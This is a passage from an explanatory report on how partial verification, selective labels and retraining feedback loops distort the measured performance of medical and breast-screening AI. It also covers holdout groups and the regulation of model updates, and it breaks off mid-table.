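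De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that corrections can also fail when every relevant fact is on record. One reason is that doctors may never test a certain kind of patient, and no weighting of the patients they do test can make up for the missing results.

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can be very unstable. In the example, finding 2 people with disease among the 40 with normal scans would give a corrected sensitivity of 77%, finding 1 would give 87%, and finding none would give 100%. A screening programme usually has few such people, since it rarely investigates anyone with a negative result. Cronin and Vickers simulated a study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the deciding test, mostly those with high scores. The test's true area under the curve was 0.75, but across 2,000 repetitions the corrected figure typically fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people would be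 about as precise if all of them had the deciding test.

Published results are fragile in the same way. In a 2003 study of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy. After correcting for the men who did not, the researchers estimated that a threshold of 4.1 would miss 82% of cancers in younger men and 65% in older men (HealthDay, *Many Prostate Cancers Missed*). The corrected area under the curve for men under 60 was 0.86, but Cronin and Vickers estimate that one more cancer among the men with very low PSA would have cut it to 0.78.

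### When missing labels make a good AI look bad

Partial verification doesn't always inflate the AI's measured performance. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases and a model that gave every case its correct probability of disease. They hid some of the labels in different ways and measured the model's performance on the cases that still had labels.

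| Cases that keep their labels | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value | Stated risks appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases (the truth) | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| Healthy people more often | 0.84 | 0.61 | Too high |
| People with the disease more often | 0.84 | 0.86 | Too low |

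A clinic that monitors only the area under the curve would therefore miss the problem in the last two rows, and one that monitors only calibration would miss it in the two rows for hard and easy cases. Weighting corrected the figures every time, but the researchers knew each case's exact chance of keeping its label, which a clinic has to estimate.

They next tried a more realistic case, with Stanford patients' records and three models that predicted whether a blood test would be abnormal. In the simulation, doctors received an alert to skip any test whose result the model could predict confidently. Skipped tests had no results, so only the harder cases had labels. The measured area under the curve fell by up to 20%, although the models were working as intended. A hospital that saw this drop might scrap a useful tool.

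Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small share of alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of them, doctors order those tests as usual, and each result is counted 20 times. Because the computer chose these cases at random, their chance of having a label is known exactly and does not depend on unrecorded judgement. In the simulation, this method recovered the true performance, though the estimate became noisier as the share withheld got smaller. A screening programme that lets an AI clear scans could similarly send a random few of the cleared scans to doctors who don't know the AI's answer.

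### Learning the wrong lesson from tested patients

A model can also learn relationships that hold only among the patients doctors chose to test. In an invented example, 1,000 patients with chest pain have a normal-looking electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. One hundred of them have a heart problem that the ECG cannot show. Their other symptoms are alarming, so doctors test 90 of them but only 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Two thirds of the tested patients with normal ECGs (90 of 135) are ill. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, 400 of them are ill, and doctors test 90% of both the ill and the healthy. A model trained on the tested patients would estimate a 67% risk for a normal ECG and a 40% risk for an abnormal one. Among untested patients, the true risk is about 1% with a normal ECG and 40% with an abnormal one.

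Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal like this in emergency patients. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. In such patients, the models predicted fairly well who would need a stent or bypass operation, with areas under the curve of 0.74 to 0.77. They then used the same scores to predict deaths and other serious heart events over the next 30 days in untested patients. The areas under the curve were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

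How well the models ranked untested patients depended heavily on the type of heart problem. A model trained to detect blocked arteries, which often change the ECG, still ranked them usefully (0.71). A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Serious events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it rated safest, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

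Part of the fall may have other causes, because the two groups had different outcomes and a serious event within 30 days does not prove that a heart problem was missed. The contrast between the blocked-artery and angina models is harder to explain this way, since both were tested on the same patients and outcomes. In simulations, weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, but including the doctors' other information did. A hospital could use this method only if it had recorded that information.

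Schubert and colleagues suggest that breast AI could have a similar problem. Some cancers, including many invasive lobular carcinomas, are hard to see on a mammogram, and doctors may find them by other means. An AI trained on every biopsy-confirmed cancer would then learn partly from mammograms in which the cancer isn't visible. They did not test this. Screening AI has performed well enough on unselected women to rule out a reversal as complete as the one for angina.

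Records of diagnosed patients can also distort what counts as typical disease. Simulations in *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* show that if doctors diagnose severe cases more readily, the records understate how common the disease is and how much it varies. Differences between groups of patients may then partly reflect who gets diagnosed, and retraining on such records can widen those differences.

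### Recovering the missed cases

The easiest way to fill in missing outcomes is to link screening records to a cancer registry, which shows who was diagnosed after a clear result. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* shows how much this can change an AI's measured performance. The AI gave its highest score to 92.7% of the cancers found by screening but only 40.0% of interval cancers. The figure for both groups combined was 79.9%.

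Flagged people have a biopsy, while cleared people are checked through registry linkage. De Groot and colleagues call this differential verification and show its effect in a study of elbow injuries. People who could not straighten their elbow had an X-ray, while most of the others had only a follow-up phone call, which missed fractures that an X-ray would show. Some of the second group had an X-ray anyway, and correcting the results with their data lowered the test's negative predictive value below the 97% that doctors wanted.

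Which cancers the registry records also depends on who gets extra tests later. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, 18 women had a cancer diagnosis after a negative mammogram. Nine of those cancers were found only because the women were at high risk and had additional MRI scans. Without MRI, some of the nine might not have been recorded for another year or more. Longer follow-up would catch more of these cancers, but it would also add cancers that did not exist at the time of the mammogram.

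Re-reading the earlier scan helps separate missed cancers from new or invisible ones. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, did this for 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image. Three radiologists found an obvious sign in 8, a subtle but significant sign in 10, a vague sign in 9 and nothing in 19. The AI had marked the right place in 10 of the 18 cancers with an obvious or significant sign, but in only 1 of the 19 where the radiologists saw nothing.

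However, these categories depend on judgement. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) classed 31.1% of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme as potentially missed. Moshina and colleagues cite a review in which the share missed through reader error ranged from 4% to 40%. Reviewers who know where the cancer is will notice signs they might have missed in ordinary work, so re-reading is better for choosing which scans to learn from than for measuring how often doctors make mistakes.

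### Testing a random sample of cleared people

None of these repairs finds disease that nobody has diagnosed yet. To find it, a programme has to test some of the people it cleared. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend giving the deciding test to a random share of them. In the prostate screening study they analysed, each man had three tests. Only one of the 221 men with three negative results had a biopsy, and only because separate software had flagged his scan. The estimate of how much disease the other 220 had therefore depended entirely on his result.

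Random checks require many scans when disease is rare. Suppose MRI scans of women immediately after breast screening cleared them would find all the later interval cancers and no others. On the NHS's round numbers, scanning 1,000 women would find about 3 cancers, and the true rate could still be from 0.6 to 9 per 1,000. Scanning 10,000 would narrow the range to 2 to 4.3 per 1,000, but if 5% of the healthy women in that group had a false alarm (an invented rate), about 500 would need further tests.

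In the Norwegian sample, women with the AI's top score made up about 9% of those without cancer but 40% of those with interval cancers. A programme could therefore lower the cost by scanning a large random share of the cleared women with top scores and a small random share of the rest, then weighting the results. It could not leave out the low scores entirely, because it would then have no data on the cancers the AI rates as safest.

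The extra test is ethically difficult because it mostly benefits the programme, while the person tested bears the risk. Doctors cannot biopsy a breast that shows nothing suspicious, because they would not know where to put the needle. De Groot and colleagues note that doctors now consider it unethical to give low-risk patients an invasive test for blood clots in the lung. MRI is easier to justify, but the programme would need consent, and women who agree may differ from those who refuse, which brings back part of the original problem. An extra reading by a doctor requires nothing of the woman, but it finds only visible cancers.

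### When a correct biopsy is a misleading label

One prostate trial checked negative results by offering biopsies to men whose PSA had never been above 4.0, the usual threshold. About 15% of those who had a biopsy had cancer. By that standard the PSA test misses many cancers, but an editorial summarised by Zepf in *Tips from Other Journals* said that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to matter and that detecting them earlier may not help. The editorial considered the 15% unsurprising because autopsies also find many prostate cancers.

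In a case of overdiagnosis, the biopsy correctly finds cancer but does not show whether that cancer would ever have caused harm. Training a model on biopsy results therefore rewards it equally for finding a harmless cancer and a deadly one. The early CAD software may have gained credit this way for the ductal carcinoma in situ it helped find.

More follow-up can't correct the label, because doctors treat nearly everyone whose cancer they find and nobody learns what would have happened without treatment. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups, as a further screening round in MASAI might allow. A developer can't tell from a group estimate which scans to relabel.

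Developers can reduce the problem by recording each cancer's size, grade and type and giving more weight to the dangerous ones. Interval cancers that cause symptoms are especially useful labels because they are unlikely to be overdiagnosed. But the most useful of them may also be the hardest to learn from, because some leave no visible sign on the earlier scan. In Moshina's review, all the invasive cancers of this kind were intermediate or high grade.

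## How can retraining on outcomes make the AI worse?

Some labels would be wrong or missing even without AI. Once a clinic uses an AI, the AI's output also affects how doctors treat patients and what they record. If developers retrain the AI on those records, the new version learns partly from the old version's effects. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data later used to train or judge it.

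### The case for retraining

A model that never changes goes out of date as patients, equipment and treatments change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested a model that predicts, soon after children arrive, whether they will need a hospital bed. On past records, the model had an expected calibration error of 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining, compared with 5.2 with no retraining.

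This was a simulation, so the predictions could not influence which children were admitted. In live use, a prediction of admission might make doctors more willing to admit a child, and some of the model's false alarms would then enter the records as correct predictions.

Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this problem in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients in Boston, about 10% of whom died. They trained a model on the first two years of data and either left it unchanged or retrained it every year. The retrained model predicted deaths much better than the unchanged one when the labels were correct, but worse when the model's errors could alter the labels.

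### How a false alarm becomes a label

The simulation used an especially harsh example. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who believe it may switch from treatment to palliative care, which aims only at comfort. The patient then dies, and the record shows a correct prediction. The opposite error doesn't change the label, because a patient who will die despite treatment, but whom the model rates as safe, gets the treatment and dies anyway. Adam and colleagues therefore altered only the labels of false alarms. They repeated these steps:

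1. The model scores a new batch of patients and flags everyone above its threshold.
2. For each patient it has wrongly flagged, the doctors adopt the prediction with a fixed probability, called "trust". Each adopted false alarm enters the record as a death.
3. All other patients keep their true labels.
4. The researchers update the model using the recorded labels.
5. They reset the threshold so that the false positive rate, measured on the recorded labels, returns to its target.

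Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will die and the model's target false positive rate is 20%, so it wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who will survive. If doctors accept half of these errors, the records would show 190 deaths instead of 100, a death rate of 19% instead of 10%. A model retrained on these records learns to predict death for patients like the 90 wrongly recorded as dying.

Resetting the threshold makes the damage worse. The records now contain 810 survivors, and the target false positive rate is 20%, so the model can flag 162 of them. At the old threshold it flags only 90, because the other 90 false alarms are now recorded as deaths. The team therefore lowers the threshold until the model flags 72 more survivors. It now flags 252 of the 900 patients who would have survived with treatment, a true false positive rate of 28%, although the rate calculated from the records is still 20%.

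If the model always ranks patients in the same order and the team sets each threshold on the newest batch alone, the rate changes like this:

next false positive rate = target + trust × (1 − target) × current false positive rate

With a target of 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of false alarms that doctors adopt | After 1 retraining | After 5 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
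| 10% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 28% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 34% | 61% | 71% |
| 100% | 36% | 74% | 100% |

This calculation shows why doctors' trust in the model matters so much, although it is simpler than the published simulation, which also used the original training data to set the threshold. The damage levels off if doctors reject half of the false alarms, but the model ends up flagging everybody if they accept them all. Adam and colleagues likewise found that the false positive rate grew uncontrollably under full trust and much more slowly when doctors were sceptical.

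### Why the area under the curve hid the damage

In the calculation above, the area under the curve (AUC) never changes, because the patients stay in the same order. The AUC also remained stable over about 50 updates when Adam and colleagues ran the simulation with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors. But the model's false positive rate kept rising, and its calibration got worse.

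The problem sometimes shows up in the AUC, which fell when the researchers used a random forest, a more flexible model that combines many decision trees. A flexible model can probably learn the details of the mislabelled patients, which changes their ranking, whereas a simple one mostly raises everybody's predicted risk.

Measures that depend on the threshold can also be misleading if a hospital calculates them from its own records. In the example with 50% trust, suppose the original model flagged 80 of the 100 patients who would die, and its true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. In the hospital's records, it would have flagged 170 of 190 deaths and cleared 720 of 810 survivors, so both measures would appear to be 89%. The hospital would conclude that the model works better in practice than in testing.

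Adam and colleagues propose treating such a rise in apparent sensitivity as a warning. Their test checks whether the model flags a larger share of recorded deaths after deployment than before. When they trained the model on only 100 patients, the test detected the loop after 30 or 40 new patients. By then, the false positive rate had risen from 5% to 25% in one case and from 20% to 46% in another. When they trained the model on 1,000 patients, the test detected the loop before the rate had noticeably risen.

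### What speeds up the loop

How fast the false positive rate rose also depended on the retraining method. It rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the newest batch of data. Refitting the model on the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended this for adapting to a new records system. Using all the data, including the original training set, slowed the rise because the older labels were still correct.

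A second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examines choices that developers make before a model goes into use. The threshold that initially best balanced predicting deaths against avoiding false alarms had a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% performed slightly worse at first but better after a few years of retraining, because it created fewer wrong labels.

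The feedback loop also harmed simpler models less. A neural network with four hidden layers predicted deaths better than logistic regression when it had correct labels and enough data, but deteriorated much faster with the loop and a false positive rate of 20%. Retraining more often did little extra harm if the developer kept all the old data, but did considerably more if old cases were dropped as new ones arrived.

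A comparison of two versions of the simulation supports having doctors review the AI's flags. In the first, the model had a false positive rate of 20%, and half of its false alarms became deaths. In the second, the rate was 10%, and all of the false alarms became deaths. Both versions had about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model deteriorated less in the first. A likely reason is that the correct labels in the first version included every kind of patient the model had wrongly flagged, which gave it evidence against its errors. Doctors' corrections would help less if automation bias made them accept the same convincing errors every time.

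These simulations are far from ordinary practice. Adam and colleagues describe the 2020 work as "a worst-case analysis", and most of the 2022 paper assumes that every false alarm becomes a death. Even in the example with 50% trust, the model causes 90 deaths among 1,000 patients and nearly doubles mortality, which a hospital would surely notice. The loop is more plausible where a false alarm changes only what a doctor writes down, because the label can then be wrong without anyone being harmed.

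### When a correct warning looks false

An accurate prognosis, or prediction of what will happen to a patient, can also change the outcome that is later used as its label. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die and treatment saves them, the record shows dangerous signs followed by survival. A model retrained on many such records would learn to underestimate the danger of those signs, which is the opposite of the error Adam and colleagues simulated.

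*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. A risk score reveals the danger, so doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. If developers then retrain the score on the original prescriptions and the later outcomes, the drug appears safer than it is.

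The old and new models are estimating different things:

first model: probability of the outcome, given the patient's data

second model: probability of the outcome, given the patient's data and doctors' response to the first model's score

The retrained model's predictions are accurate only because doctors acted on the first model's scores, and they stop doing so when the first model is replaced. Suppose certain patients have a 40% risk of a bad outcome without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone with a score above 20%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and 10% have the bad outcome. The retrained model predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. The next version predicts 40% again, and with enough data this would continue, with each version fitting the previous period's outcomes but mispredicting the next period's.

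The scores settle if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose the share of these patients whom doctors treat equals the score. A score of 40% then leads to an actual rate of 28%, because 40% of the patients are treated and treatment lowers each one's risk by 30 points. After retraining, the score of 28% leads to a rate of 31.6%, and later versions settle near 31%. That score is well calibrated, and it includes the effect of the treatment it prompts. But it understates the 40% risk these patients face without treatment, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

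Liley and colleagues prove that the scores keep swinging if a one-point rise in the score lowers the actual risk by a point or more near the value where the scores would otherwise settle. They also show that a stable score does not always lead to the fewest bad outcomes, and that a better model can appear to perform worse once doctors act on it, so a hospital might reject a useful update.

Recalibration can make a model worse in the same way. If a model correctly predicts 100 deaths without treatment and doctors prevent 20 of them, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.8. Lowering the model's scores to match would make it understate the risk to untreated patients.

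### How large is the effect?

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect of successful warnings using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In their main test, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and retrained a mortality model after each one. Before each retraining, they relabelled a fixed share of the correctly predicted deaths as survivals.

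Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%. This relative loss of 39% matches the top of the 9% to 39% range that HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) gives for the version published in 2023.

Specificity fell surprisingly far for so few changed labels. Averaged over all the retrainings, it was 60% with no changed labels, 48% when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 41% when 50% did. A tenfold increase in successful warnings therefore less than doubled the loss. One possible explanation is that the simulation also turned 1% of correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent neglect of patients the model had rated as safe. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the retrained model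 would have had to flag more patients who looked healthy. Specificity also varied widely between periods, so the result of a single retraining is weak evidence of the typical effect.

Using one model can make a new model worse, even if no doctor has ever used the new one. Vaid and colleagues simulated doctors using a model to prevent acute kidney injury, then trained a second model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings were effective, 185 of those 404 patients survived in the simulation, and the second model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. Its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

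Estimates from a real hospital are smaller. Since 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when patients on its medical wards may deteriorate. For the 2025 poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The researchers estimated that alerts prevented about 10% of the deteriorations that the model had correctly predicted. When they simulated retraining with that figure, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up.

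This is the most realistic estimate available, but only the alerts and the responses to them come from real data. Nobody can observe which patients would have deteriorated without an alert, and the change in AUC is simulated. The AUC may also understate the harm, since specificity fell further than the AUC in Vaid's simulations. If each retraining lowered the AUC by 0.02, five retrainings would lower it from 0.80 to 0.70, so small losses matter to a hospital that retrains often.

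### Why cancer screening is different

A mammogram reading is a diagnosis of what a woman has now, so telling her doctor that she may have cancer doesn't change whether she has it. Vaid and colleagues therefore describe diagnostic models as "immune to label inversions", meaning that their predictions don't change the outcomes. This is true of the disease itself, but a diagnosis can still change the recorded outcome by affecting what doctors look for and write down.

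In breast screening, further tests correct most of the AI's false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags a woman and the programme recalls her, the clinic finds no cancer and records her as healthy. The next version learns from her scan not to repeat the error, so the feedback loop that Adam and colleagues simulated mostly cannot start. Cancers that both the AI and the doctors miss are the larger problem, because their scans are labelled healthy in the training data.

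Suppose 1,000 women have the same faint sign on their scans and 30 of them have cancer. An AI trained on complete follow-up gives each of them a risk of 3%. The programme's threshold is 2%, so the AI flags them all. If the clinic tests them all and finds the 30 cancers, a retrained version will still estimate 3%.

If the threshold is 4%, the AI flags none of them. The doctors find 10 of the cancers on their own, and the other 20 women with cancer are recorded as healthy. A version retrained on these records will estimate the women's risk of cancer at 1%. If the programme later lowered its threshold to 2% to find more cancers, the original AI would flag these women but the retrained one would not.

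Triage can make this worse because when fewer doctors read low-scoring scans, fewer cancers are recorded and low scores look safer. Two doctors might find 10 of the 30 cancers, giving a recorded risk of 1%, while one doctor might find only 7, giving 0.7%. If the AI cleared the scans on its own, the programme would find none until symptoms appeared or the next screen was due, and the recorded risk until then would be 0%.

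Labels can also be wrong for cases the AI flags, because arbitrators may wrongly dismiss the flag, as they did for 93 cancers in the AIMS study. A version retrained on their decisions might seem to have improved because it agreed with doctors more often and caused fewer arbitrations.

Follow-up can correct many of these labels, but in the UK this can take three years or more. Retraining on last year's cases therefore uses the least reliable healthy labels. Waiting for follow-up is safer. Using recent scans only for confirmed cancers and older scans for the healthy group would also avoid these unreliable labels, but the AI might then learn to recognise newer X-ray machines instead of the disease.

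Retraining can also reinforce overdiagnosis. If an AI is good at finding harmless in situ cancers, doctors will confirm more of them, and the next version will have more examples from which to learn to find them.

The loop is more dangerous where no test settles the diagnosis. For many chest X-rays, the only label is the radiologist's report. If the radiologist saw the AI's answer and accepted a false alarm, the report records it as a real finding, just as in Adam's simulation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports to check an imaging AI at several hospitals. This provides labels quickly, but the language model can make mistakes. Even if it extracted every diagnosis correctly, a label would not be independent of the imaging AI if the radiologist had seen the AI's answer before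 writing the report.

### Removing the affected cases

The simplest remedy is to retrain without the cases that the AI may have influenced. In both of their papers, Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every new case that the model had flagged. This worked better than dropping only the flagged cases the model was least confident about. But breaking the feedback loop may not explain all of the benefit, because dropping these cases improved the AUC on the same hospital data even when there was no loop.

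Removing affected patients from the training data also discards most of the new examples of the disease. Vaid and colleagues found that removing them did not fully restore performance, and they warn that it makes an already rare outcome even rarer in the data.

For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule that removed patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and they suggest that it may reduce the damage. But the rule removes false alarms as well as patients whom doctors saved. Suppose 100 patients have an alert, 30 deteriorate, doctors save 7 and 63 were never in danger. Of these 100, the rule keeps only the 30 who deteriorate, so the data contain no evidence that the model ever raises a false alarm.

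In breast screening, dropping flagged cases from the retraining data would often be a mistake, because recalled women have the most reliable labels. The doubtful labels belong to women whom the programme cleared or whose flags the arbitrators dismissed.

Software cannot yet reliably find the wrong labels by itself. Adam and colleagues (2022) tried three ways of identifying labels that the model's errors had flipped, and none did better than chance on data about loan applicants.

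### Recording what the doctor saw and did

A clinic can choose which cases to remove much more precisely if it knows which ones the AI affected. Adam and colleagues suggest recording the doctor's opinion before the doctor sees the AI's prediction and again immediately after. To limit the extra work, they suggest doing this only for a random sample of patients.

A useful screening record would include the AI's version and score, whether each reader had seen them, each reader's decision, and the tests that followed. A developer could then tell whether a healthy label was based on a clinic's examination or on a doctor agreeing with the AI. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Eskenazi reports that Vaid recommends that health systems promptly begin tracking patients affected by predictions.

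Recording which patients had a prediction that doctors acted on does not supply the missing outcome. When Vaid and colleagues gave the model this information, the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

### Keeping a group without the AI

Labels are more dependable when they come from a randomly chosen group of patients whom doctors treat without seeing the AI's score. This is the same idea as the random withholding of alerts that Corbin and colleagues proposed, and it means these patients lose any benefit the AI provides. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives methods for choosing the size of this group and demonstrates them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

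The number of bad outcomes to minimise is:

total = people in the group × risk without the AI + everyone else × risk with an AI trained on the group

In an invented population of 100,000, the risk is 10% without the AI, 9% with an AI trained on 1,000 people, 8.14% with one trained on 7,000, and 8.05% with one trained on 20,000.

| People without the AI | Bad outcomes among them | Bad outcomes among the rest | Total |
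| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8,910 | 9,010 |
| 7,000 | 700 | 7,570 | 8,270 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 6,440 | 8,440 |

A very small group produces a poor model for everyone else, while a very large one denies the AI to too many people. At the best of the three sizes, about 130 people in the group have a bad outcome that the AI would have prevented. That is hard to justify to them, even though the population as a whole does better. Liley and colleagues say this approach needs careful ethical consideration.

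The ethical problem is smaller in a screening programme where two doctors already read every scan, because the group without the AI would receive the usual care. The control group of a randomised trial such as MASAI could serve the same purpose, and *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) recommends using trial control groups to evaluate models in general. The AI would not influence these labels, but the programme would still need follow-up to find the cancers that both doctors missed.

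### Estimating what would have happened

Causal models estimate the missing outcome, which is what would have happened without treatment, from data on how doctors responded to each score and how much their treatment changed the risk. In principle this avoids withholding the AI from anyone, but Liley and colleagues consider it often impractical because it requires such complete knowledge of doctors' actions and the effects of treatment.

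Researchers correct for missing labels by weighting the untreated patients, but this fails if doctors treat everyone above a threshold. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* therefore proposes a method that uses data from both treated and untreated patients in a trial.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) estimates a treatment's effect by comparing many patients just above and just below the threshold. These patients have nearly the same risk, but only those above the threshold are due to receive the treatment. The method allows for occasional changes to the model or the threshold. The comparison is most informative near the threshold and much less informative for patients with very high scores. It also fails if doctors can adjust the information they enter to move a patient above the threshold.

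These methods are less necessary in breast screening, because follow-up or an extra test can often show directly whether a woman already had cancer when she was scanned.

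## How is a retrained version approved and watched?

Most diagnostic AI in use is locked, meaning it does not change between approved versions, so it does not learn from new cases as it reads them. The main reason for locking is that a trial tests one version, and the results may not hold for another. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains that a locked model cannot get worse through a bad update but can go out of date.

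The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only locked algorithms and reviewed each later version separately. Few approved AI devices have any reported retraining after release, according to *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026), which cites *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), an analysis of FDA-approved devices.

A regulator also can't assume that a new version is an improvement. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that companies have sometimes changed medical products mainly for profit. For example, frequent changes to a product make it hard for competitors to show that theirs is better.

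### From new cases to a new version

An AI that learned safely from its results would need a routine for every update:

1. Collect new cases with reliable labels, and record which labels the AI may have influenced.
2. Train a candidate version while the approved version stays in use.
3. Test both versions on the same cases, none of which the candidate has seen.
4. Run the candidate in shadow mode on live cases.
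5. Release it, preferably at a few sites first.
6. Keep the old version available, and decide beforehand what results would bring it back.

It is hard to keep the test cases separate from the training data. If a woman's 2023 mammogram is in the training data and her 2026 mammogram is in the test, the AI may score well partly because it was trained on an earlier image of the same breasts. Test cases also become less reliable when they are reused. If a developer tries 20 equally good candidates on the same cases and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is mostly due to luck, so each round of updates needs some new test cases.

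Shadow mode can reveal problems that old scans don't, as it did in London when Kelly and colleagues found that their thresholds flagged far too many women. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, ran a commercial AI silently for eight months alongside the usual double reading in South Birmingham. In that time the human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer, which is a modest number for comparing the AI with the readers. Shadow mode also can't show how doctors will react to a new version's advice, because they don't see it.

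Going back to the old version may not be safe if the clinic has since replaced its X-ray machines. As a precaution, the clinic can keep the old version running silently after the release to check how it performs on current scans.

Recalibration carries less risk than retraining because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that simple updates are often very effective in medicine, where new data arrive slowly. Complete retraining can adapt a model to more complicated changes, but the model is also more likely to learn chance patterns.

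### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the original product by submitting a predetermined change control plan that describes them. The FDA proposed an early form of this idea in 2019. It issued draft guidance in 2023 and finalised it in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version dates from August 2025.

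FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it describes without a new application for each. The guidance covers the three main routes to the US market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for devices with the highest risk. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains which changes still require a new submission.

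ContaCT, which the FDA allowed onto the market in 2018, predates the policy but illustrates what such a plan might contain. The software checks brain scans for blocked large blood vessels and alerts a specialist if it detects one. In testing it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that its maker might later want to train it on more images or add information from patients' records. A plan could cover the extra images fairly easily by specifying the source of the new scans, the test cases and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. Adding patients' records is riskier, because what hospitals record, and for whom, changes over time.

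The European Union regulates these products under its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, and its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the rules on systems that keep learning are in the AI Act. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, is similar to the American approach. A change does not count as a substantial modification that needs a new assessment if the maker specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. The EU has since amended the Act, so a maker would have to check which duties now apply and from what date.

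When a regulator approves a plan in advance, much of its work shifts from judging each new version to judging the test that future versions must pass. If the test is badly designed, a long series of updates can pass it and together make the AI much worse.

### How small losses add up

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90%, and its plan allows any update that is at most two percentage points less sensitive than the version in use. The maker introduces ten updates, each one point less sensitive than the version before it. Every update passes, but sensitivity falls to 80% by the tenth. In a population with 60 cancers, the original would find 54 and the tenth update would find 48.

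Comparing every update with the original prevents this. The updates with sensitivities of 89% and 88% still pass, but the third, at 87%, fails because it is three points below the original. If the test measures sensitivity accurately, no approved version can fall below 88%.

Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last one approved. It can happen without the maker intending it. The maker might want a simpler or cheaper model, or repeatedly mistake chance patterns in its data for improvements. Requiring each update to improve at least one measure doesn't prevent the loss. If one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25, both measures end up 1.25 points lower.

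Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated exactly this pattern, with a margin of five points. They also simulated a maker whose proposals improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version under four rules:

| Rule for approving an update | Proposals that steadily get worse | Proposals that rise and fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
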